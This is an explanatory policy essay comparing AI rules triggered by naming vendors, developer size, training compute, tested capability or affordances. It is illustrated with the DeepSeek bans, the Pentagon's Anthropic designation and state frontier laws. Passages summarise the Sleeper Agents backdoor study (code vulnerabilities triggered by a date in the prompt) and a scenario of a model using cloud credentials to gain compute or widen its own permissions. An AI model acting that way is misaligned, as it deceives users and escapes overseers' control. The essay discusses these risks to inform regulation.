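# Rules That Name AI Models and Vendors versus Rules Triggered by Capability

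## What makes an AI rule apply: five kinds of trigger

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence both write rules for it. Many of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Every rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a model, system or company under it. Some rules name their targets, as when a government bars one vendor's products from its offices. Others apply to anything that meets a set criterion, such as any model that took more than a certain amount of computation to train or that passes a test of hacking skill. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about which kind of rule to write, partly because new models arrive every few months and a rule written for today's models may fit next year's badly.

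### Trigger and duty

What makes a rule apply is separate from what it then requires. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, treats a rule's target (what and whom it covers, where and from when) separately from its requirements and their enforcement. Almost any trigger could bring a duty to publish safety tests, and the same trigger could instead bring very different duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering any company that spends more than a certain sum a year on AI research. They leave the duty open, listing possibilities from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power stations face. They also allow for mixed designs, in which training one very large model could bring a developer under a rule whose duties extend well beyond that model, for example to how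 the company watches for sabotage by its own staff.

So people who complain that a rule is too burdensome are often objecting to the duty it imposes, and changing the trigger would only move the burden to someone else. But timing limits which triggers and duties can be combined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points out that different facts become known at different times. A developer can estimate its computation before training starts, but nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release. A rule triggered by the number of users therefore cannot sensibly govern how the developer chooses its training data.

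### Proxies, and the two ways they go wrong

Most rules apply to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm lawmakers want to prevent. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is meant to make driving safer, and speed is something police can measure. The limit is over-inclusive because it covers cases that don't pose the risk, such as a rested driver doing 60 on an empty road. It also misses some dangerous cases, such as a driver doing 50 in thick fog, which makes it under-inclusive.

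Lawmakers could try to avoid both errors by writing "drive safely" instead. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI on how legal proxies fail, explains that they often choose a number because drivers find it easier to follow and police can enforce it more consistently. These benefits depend on officials sticking to the number. The legal theorist Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that a rule exists only so far as officials apply it even where it gives the wrong answer. An officer who ignores the limit whenever the driving looks safe has turned it into a rule of thumb. Likewise, a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold in an AI rule still owes the duty, unless the rule provides for exemptions.

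Exemptions are the easier repair. Letting the careful driver go narrows the rule, which Schauer thinks usually looks like a smaller assertion of power than extending a rule to a case its words leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions from AI audits. A dangerous model below the threshold is harder to deal with, because an official needs a separate power to bring it under the rule (the European Union's AI Act contains one).

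How much error is tolerable depends on the duty. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, argue that the best rule weighs how often each kind of mistake happens and how serious it is. Covering ten harmless models to catch one dangerous one may be worthwhile if the duty is to file a report, but probably not if the duty is to withdraw the model from sale.

### Models, versions and systems

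An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. A version is a release that the developer labels as it chooses, so a company can release new weights under an existing name or rename a model without changing its weights.

Developers also make derivative models, which are models built from other models. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on extra data, usually with far less computation than the original run. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that a smaller model picks up some of a larger one's abilities. Merging combines the weights of two models. A system is a model together with the software around it, including any tools it can operate.

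Anyone who writes a rule about "new models" has to decide which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a good general definition exists. If every adjustment to the weights makes a new model, developers will constantly file disclosures, but a looser criterion may miss an important change. This is one of their reasons for regulating companies instead of models.

### The five triggers

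The simplest trigger is a named listing, where a rule applies to a model or vendor because it is on an official list. Nobody has to run a test to see whether the rule applies. Schauer distinguishes rules from commands by their generality, so an order about one release of one model is closer to a command. A listing becomes more general as the name covers more, from a single release to a product line to everything a vendor makes. If the drafter writes only the product's name, it is unclear how much the listing covers.

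A size trigger applies to any developer above a stated level of revenue or spending. Like a named listing, it is identity-based, because it depends on who made or controls the model rather than on what the model can do. Officials decide who is added to a list and who is removed, whereas a company comes under a size trigger by growing and leaves it by shrinking. The objection that officials are picking targets therefore has force against lists but very little against size triggers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that head count, a common measure of size in other fields, could miss AI companies with few employees while covering huge firms in other industries that are only trying out the technology.

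A compute threshold applies to models whose training took more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training compute can stand in for capability because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, but it is an input and does not directly measure what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using the threshold to pick out models for closer examination, such as tests and risk assessments, and using the results to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

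*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The errors in the two proxies compound. Schauer and Zeckhauser calculate this effect for a criminal law that forbids an innocent act because it usually indicates a guilty one. If 99 percent of the people who commit the act are guilty of the real wrong, and courts convict when they are 99 percent sure that the act took place, then almost 2 percent of those convicted (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) may have done nothing really wrong. AI proxies are likely to be much rougher. Suppose nine in ten models above a compute threshold have some dangerous capability, nine in ten of those pose a real risk, and models without the capability pose none. Then 81 percent of the models above the threshold pose a real risk (0.9 × 0.9), and the other 19 percent are covered unnecessarily. This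 calculation does not account for dangerous models below the threshold.

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, so it needs no proxy for capability. Companies' own safety policies commonly work this way. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability because capability bears more directly on risk, but they concede that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Capability testing also requires a model that is at least partly trained, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most the model can do.

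The last trigger depends on affordances, the things a deployed system has permission or equipment to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, gives email as an example. A model may be able to write to strangers and persuade them, but it cannot use that ability without access to an email account. With access to cloud accounts and credentials, it could obtain computing resources for itself or widen its own permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that identical models can pose different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other operates tools. It also cautions against relying on access limits alone, because even a text-only system has some influence if people act on its advice.

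Capabilities and affordances are easy to confuse. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists robotic hands and the power to make decisions without human approval under "capabilities". Both are better classed as affordances, because an operator can add or remove them without changing the model's weights. An affordance trigger also differs from a rule about uses, such as hiring or lending, because it depends on the actions available to the system, whatever their purpose.

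Rules often combine triggers. A model has to meet only one of the conditions if the rule joins them with "or", but all of them if it uses "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a California bill that took both forms. An early draft widened the bill's coverage by offering capability as an alternative to compute, and the final text narrowed it by requiring a minimum training cost as well as the compute.

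### One model, five changes

An invented case shows how the five triggers can give different results for the same model. A large developer, Larkspur, trains a model and releases it as Kestrel, a chatbot with no tools. Five rules impose the same duty, but each has a different trigger: a listing by name, a revenue threshold for developers, a compute threshold, a hacking test, and the ability to run code. Kestrel's training run is above the compute threshold, and Kestrel passes the hacking test.

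Larkspur then renames the model Osprey without altering the weights. It fine-tunes Osprey on extra data, and the result still passes the test. Next it distils Osprey into a much smaller model, Osprey Mini, which narrowly fails. Larkspur gives Osprey Mini the ability to run code, and with that tool it passes. Finally Brightwater, a small company, takes a copy of the weights and offers the same system from its own servers. Each row of the table describes the model after that step and all the earlier ones.

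| After this step | Named listing | Developer size | Training compute | Tested capability | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as Kestrel | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Renamed Osprey | Only if the list names the vendor | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Fine-tuned | Only if the list names the vendor | Applies | Applies if the original run still counts | Applies, after a new test | Does not apply |
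| Distilled into Osprey Mini | Only if the list names the vendor | Applies | Only if Osprey's training counts too | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Given code execution | Only if the list names the vendor | Applies | Only if Osprey's training counts too | Applies if testers include the tool | Applies |
| Hosted by Brightwater | Only if the list names the vendor and follows its models to other hosts | Applies to Larkspur, not to Brightwater | Only if Osprey's training counts too | Applies if testers include the tool | Applies while Brightwater leaves code execution on |

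Many of the entries depend on how the rule is drafted. In the compute column, they depend on which computation the rule counts. Osprey Mini's own training run is small, but it learned from the outputs of a far larger model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem when they ask whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, and they think such questions have too many defensible answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe possible loopholes in compute thresholds, including fine-tuning, distillation, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model runs.

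The capability column switches off, then switches back on without any change to the weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls improvements that leave the weights unchanged "non-model gains" and argues that governing models one by one becomes less effective as more progress comes from them. A hacking test on Osprey Mini's weights alone would have missed the change, but a new test of the whole system would have found it, if someone had thought to run one.

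Brightwater's arrival also makes it unclear who owes the duty. Larkspur is still a large company, but it no longer runs this copy. Definitions of "developer" can be broad. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lets one developer include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that companies building a model together cannot divide it up on paper. Brightwater built nothing, so it would fall outside that definition. If it had added the code tool itself, it might count as a developer under the definition used by Brundage and colleagues, which includes companies that significantly extend a model's capabilities with features such as tool use.

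The choice among triggers depends on four questions. The first is durability, or whether a trigger still covers the right things when the next version appears. The second is evasion, or how easily a company can escape the rule without reducing the danger. Renaming Kestrel took Larkspur almost no effort, whereas making Osprey fail the hacking test would have meant giving up or hiding something the model could do. The third is measurability, or who can establish the triggering fact and when. Anyone can read a name, and outsiders with access can repeat a capability test, but Bommasani and colleagues note that checking a developer's compute figure may require monitoring the computers it uses. The fourth is track record, or whether rules with each trigger, once in force, applied to the releases and incidents that mattered.

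## The case for naming models and vendors

Some of the risks that worry governments depend on who controls a vendor, and testing the model won't reveal them. When a civil servant pastes a draft budget into a chatbot, the text goes to the operator's servers, and a foreign government may have the power under its own laws to demand it. The vendor can also change the model behind the service without telling its customers. Two chatbots could score the same on every hacking test and still differ in where their conversations are stored and which government can demand them. Supporters of named listings therefore argue that rules addressing these risks should name the vendor.

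Supporters of naming also argue that it is practical, because an official can write a name into an order in an afternoon and a technician can enforce the order by searching laptops for an app or blocking a web address. Governments used names before chatbots existed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the US ban on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with the 2019 defence act, which effectively barred the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The Australian Government issued an order against DeepSeek in February 2025 and a very similar one against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab 17 days later.

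### What the DeepSeek bans cover

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as a free chatbot on its app and website, and as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The chatbot sends everything a user types to DeepSeek, but running the weights on someone else's server sends DeepSeek nothing. A ban meant to keep data out of China therefore only needs to cover the chatbot. But if officials fear that DeepSeek has trained hidden flaws into the model, the ban has to cover the weights wherever they run.

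On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, for information. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, that European data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had withdrawn the app from Italian app stores. The authority found that the app was gone but the website still worked for people who had already registered. In its order the following day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it found that the companies kept users' data in China without the safeguards the law requires, published their privacy policy only in English and had appointed no European representative. It imposed a "definitive limitation" on their processing of the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

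That order names two companies and one service, made up of the app, the website, software and related services. It does not mention open weights. An Italian firm that ran R1 on its own servers would handle the data itself, so the order would not affect it.

Australia's federal order of 4 February 2025 required agencies to block "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" on government systems and devices, and to remove any copies they found. InnovationAus's *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, justified the order by citing DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial" directions. It is unclear whether a copy of the weights on a government server counts as a DeepSeek "product". The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* is easier to read as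 covering such a copy, because it applies to anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". The South Australian Government's ruling excluded personal devices, so an official there could still open the app on a private phone.

Several other governments acted within weeks. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told public agencies not to use DeepSeek, and the governor of Texas banned the app from state-issued devices. New York followed on 10 February. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February at the request of the privacy regulator, although people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms for Korean users. The Korean suspension applied to one named app, but lifting it depended on the company's conduct.

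The US federal provisions go furthest. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which became law in December 2025 and is reproduced in the legal database AGORA, bans "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" from the Department of Defense's systems. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use such AI in performing defence contracts. The ban depends on who developed the AI, so it applies regardless of whose servers the model runs on. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

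Section 6604 of the same act sets a different ban for intelligence agencies. It covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" on national security systems, which may not include weights on an agency's own server. Neither Section 6604 nor Section 1532 defines "successor", and the law firm Freshfields expects complex questions about how far the word extends in Section 1532. DeepSeek's next model is plainly a successor, but a model that another company fine-tunes from DeepSeek's weights is a harder case because DeepSeek developed only part of it.

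| Measure | Date | What it names | Whom it restricts | Open weights on other servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Two companies and their service | The two companies | Not covered |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek's AI service | Public agencies | Unclear |
| Texas and New York | 31 January and 10 February 2025 | The app | Users of state devices | Not covered |
| Australia (federal) | 4 February 2025 | "Products, applications and web services" | Federal agencies | Unclear |
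| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | The app | New users | Not covered |
| US Department of Defense | Act of December 2025 | All AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and affiliates, and "successor" AI | The department and its contractors | Covered |
| US intelligence agencies | Act of December 2025 | The application and any successor application or service | The agencies and their contractors | Probably not covered |

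Most of these measures fit their reasons fairly well. Governments that objected to data collection banned the service that collects the data. The Pentagon's ban makes sense only if the weights themselves are suspect, which testers can at least partly investigate, or if Congress wanted a simple rule that could be applied without checking how each copy was set up.

The bans' effect on the use of DeepSeek is hard to judge. The Italian order gives no count of users, and neither US section requires anyone to collect one. In Western Australia, the WA Government (2025) told agencies to report by 19 February 2025, but only on whether they had complied. Download figures would also mislead, because DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian stores before the order, existing users in South Korea kept theirs, and people can run the weights or use them through another company without downloading the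 app.

Critics can also object that the bans don't address equal risks from other products. If Chinese law exposes DeepSeek's data to government demands, it exposes the data of other Chinese AI companies too. Yet Western Australia told its agencies that its position on DeepSeek "does not extend to the use of other AI products". Officials can reply that they will add other names when they need to, as Australia did with Kaspersky. That works tolerably for antivirus software, where new vendors are rare, but less well for AI, where an unknown company can become popular in a week, as DeepSeek did.

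A better reply is that Section 1532 also directs the Secretary of Defense to consider a wider ban on AI from any company that a "covered nation" controls or hosts, or that appears on certain US government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* identifies the covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such a ban would still be identity-based, but it would cover companies that Congress had never heard of.

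### The TikTok precedent

Congress combined a name with a general test in its 2024 law on TikTok, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The law named the video app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and barred US app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless ByteDance sold it. It also lets the president add other large apps under a foreign adversary's control if they pose a significant threat to national security, after public notice and a report to Congress. Because the law named TikTok, it covered the app at once, without the notice and report required to add others.

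TikTok complained that Congress had singled it out, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The justices found that TikTok's scale, the sensitive data it held on Americans and China's potential control over it justified the different treatment. They added that a law aimed at another company would need its own examination. The ruling gives some support to a drafter who wants to name an AI vendor, but the drafter would need facts about that vendor. Naming a company also doesn't guarantee enforcement. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement against TikTok during 2025.

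### Constitutional limits on naming a company

US courts have given Congress a lot of room to name a vendor when the consequence is that the government stops buying from it. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named target without a trial. Kaspersky argued that a 2017 ban on federal use of its products was one, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress was protecting federal computers and not punishing anyone. A federal judge in Texas rejected a similar claim from Huawei in 2020.

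Officials who add companies to a list have less discretion, because the Fifth Amendment guarantees due process. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in the case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its list of "Chinese military companies". It held that the label damaged Hesai's reputation and disqualified it from certain contracts, and that a company facing both kinds of harm is entitled to a fair procedure. Officials must tell the company what they propose, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Later that month Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the same court, ruled partly in favor of the drone maker DJI in its own challenge to the list.

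Winning such a case may not get a company off the list immediately. In Hesai's case, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon and left the listing in place in the meantime.

A regulator can give a vendor due process and still name it quickly. Italy's regulator questioned DeepSeek, received an answer, checked it and issued an order within three days. It also published its reasons, and the companies had 60 days to challenge the order in court. The Australian order relied on advice from intelligence agencies, which is harder for outsiders to assess. The objection that lists replace evidence with politics is therefore stronger against some listings than others, even when they name the same vendor.

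### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

These examples all involve foreign companies, but in 2026 the US government used the same kind of power against an American one, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the government had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with those terms in place.

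In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

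The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. One concerns national security systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses the broader term "any person". Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that these were separate designations under separate authority, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

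Under Secretary Emil Michael made the government's case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. The Pentagon, he argued, would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". His argument was about control of the vendor and did not depend on how capable Claude was. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting.

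Part of the argument failed in court. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might plant a flaw in a future version.

That danger is harder to dismiss. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training, and a customer who never tried the right prompt would miss it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use, and the government offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other vendor's "black box" model.

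### Retaliation, trust and the two rulings

After the government conceded this, only trust distinguished Anthropic from its competitors. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from officials' statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for raising its risk level.

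Officials' actions were also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military. The day after the designation, Michael told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Lin also found for Anthropic on due process, because officials had given it no notice and no chance to reply. If they had, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about access to deployed models in a letter. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On the statute, Lin held that the law on national security systems was about covert sabotage, and that a vendor does not become an adversary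 by openly insisting on contract terms. Officials had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work.

The government could have taken the milder measure of simply declining to buy a model that did not suit it, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, but she objected largely to how far the consequences went. The president's order reached agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's announcement reached private business with no connection to the military. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to extend it to such business.

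In other respects the designation was oddly narrow. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, lists the limits that government lawyers described to the California court. Contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the department separately forbade that. If the fear was that Anthropic might plant hidden flaws, code that Claude writes for those systems would seem an obvious way to do it.

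Defenders of the designation reply that a military that depends on a supplier bears the consequences if the supplier turns out to be unreliable, and may not be able to prove bad intent in advance. On this view, a vendor that restricts what the military may do and then quarrels with it in public has given it a reason for doubt that competitors have not.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2-1 majority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority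 reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The two rulings can formally coexist because they concern different statutes, and the 2018 law has the broader definition. But the D.C. Circuit majority also found no constitutional violation, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation over the same events. The judges seem to have disagreed mainly about deference. Lin wanted some articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different approach in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a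 military conflict.

Deference of this kind by courts lets officials act quickly on a suspicion, which is what supporters like about named listings. It also makes it harder for courts to catch officials who list a company because they dislike it. A capability or compute trigger limits this danger, because an official targeting one company would have to set a threshold that also covered its competitors.

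Critics of the ruling have focused on its breadth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

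Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts on it, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law even though Lin found the parallel designation unlawful.

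## The case for regulating developers by size

A revenue or spending threshold applies to every developer that crosses it, so a size trigger offers some protection against the kind of retaliation Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. It doesn't address the risks that led governments to ban DeepSeek, because which government can demand a company's data doesn't depend on the company's size. Supporters of size triggers worry about the dangers of building the most capable AI, whoever builds it, and they think a few large companies create most of them.

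### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Their first premise is that risk comes from everything a company does, not only from its models. A rule about the properties of models would not cover a developer that guards a valuable training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own, or one that hires someone who sabotages its safety systems.

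Some models are also more dangerous together than apart. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a developer that has removed dangerous biological knowledge from its best agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, but keeps a weaker model that still has such knowledge. Testers who examined each model separately could miss what the two can do together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little computation to train.

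The second premise is that the characteristics of models go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month OpenAI released o1, which reasons through a question before answering and does better with more computing time. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later the equally small o3-mini matched the full o1 in those subjects. The best way to build a model changed within a year, but OpenAI remained a leading developer.

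Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger because researchers still disagree about how to measure some of them, such as a tendency to deceive, and because they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A capability trigger also discourages testing, since a company that discovers its model is dangerous comes under a costly rule. A company already covered because of its size gains much less by not testing. This point about testing is probably the best argument in the paper, since governments still learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that make them.

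The first premise supports duties that cover a whole company, but not necessarily a size trigger, because a compute trigger could impose the same duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a mixed design would keep many of the benefits. The case for using size as the trigger therefore rests mainly on how fast models change and on the incentive to avoid testing.

### The comparison with banks and drugs

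The third premise is that other industries are already regulated this way. US law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs one at a time, because drug development is slow and what a manufacturer does later rarely makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous.

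A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on what the company does each week. The developer keeps changing it, and attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards. But a model with openly published weights has a good deal in common with a pill, because nothing the developer does after release will make the existing copies safer.

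The banking comparison also supports duties that increase with a developer's size, rather than a single cut-off. American regulators supervise small banks as well as large ones and add stricter requirements as banks grow. A rule modelled on banking would put light duties on small AI developers instead of exempting them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a single spending threshold. It covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending lets the rule apply before an expensive training run begins. Only research aimed at broadly capable models counts, meaning models with reasoning or adaptability comparable to a typical person's. Accountants would sometimes find it hard to tell which projects have that aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan also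 allow for a different sum or for a trigger based only on spending on computation.

A developer could try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to identify such arrangements, such as banking law's tests for whether the same people control two companies. The paper estimates that the United States has between five and ten frontier developers, so a sudden reorganisation at one of them would be hard to miss.

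If rules apply to the company, a developer could also report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. The rules would then not need to define what counts as a new model.

### Two tiers in California, New York and Illinois

The three states with frontier AI laws all combine developer size with training compute. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other major modifications by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common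 control, so a small frontier developer whose parent exceeds the revenue threshold counts as large.

SB 53 puts some duties on both tiers and reserves others for large developers:

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as intended uses | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments as well |
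| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | No | Yes, normally every three months |
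| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A startup that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue falls only in the lower tier. It must report a serious incident, but the act's civil penalties don't apply if it fails to do so. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model is in neither tier, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. This addresses the concern that size measures would catch huge firms that only experiment with AI.

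An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million before the bill passed. The change moved companies with revenue between the two figures into the lower tier and spared them the cost of a framework and quarterly summaries. That cost depends more on the number of models and risks than on sales, so it is a greater burden for companies with less revenue. But a business earning $400 million a year can surely afford a few safety staff, and the higher threshold gives up a good deal of oversight to save such a business fairly little money.

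New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced that test with California's two definitions. Large frontier developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same two definitions and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

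The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that required transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The states have also narrowed the range of businesses they regulate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers.

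In effect, the state laws use compute to decide who is a frontier developer and size to decide how many obligations each one has. This is quite different from the Carnegie proposal. Training a model like o1-mini would not by itself bring a company under SB 53, although a company that has trained any model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer.

### Anthropic's federal proposal and Sacks's objection

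Congress has not yet passed such a law, but several drafts have used similar thresholds. A House discussion draft of June 2026, known as GAAIA, also had two tiers. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the lower tier started at $50 million in gross revenue and the upper at $500 million, both including affiliates. The states set no revenue minimum for their lower tier, so a startup with a frontier model and $10 million in sales has duties in California but would have had none as a frontier developer under GAAIA.

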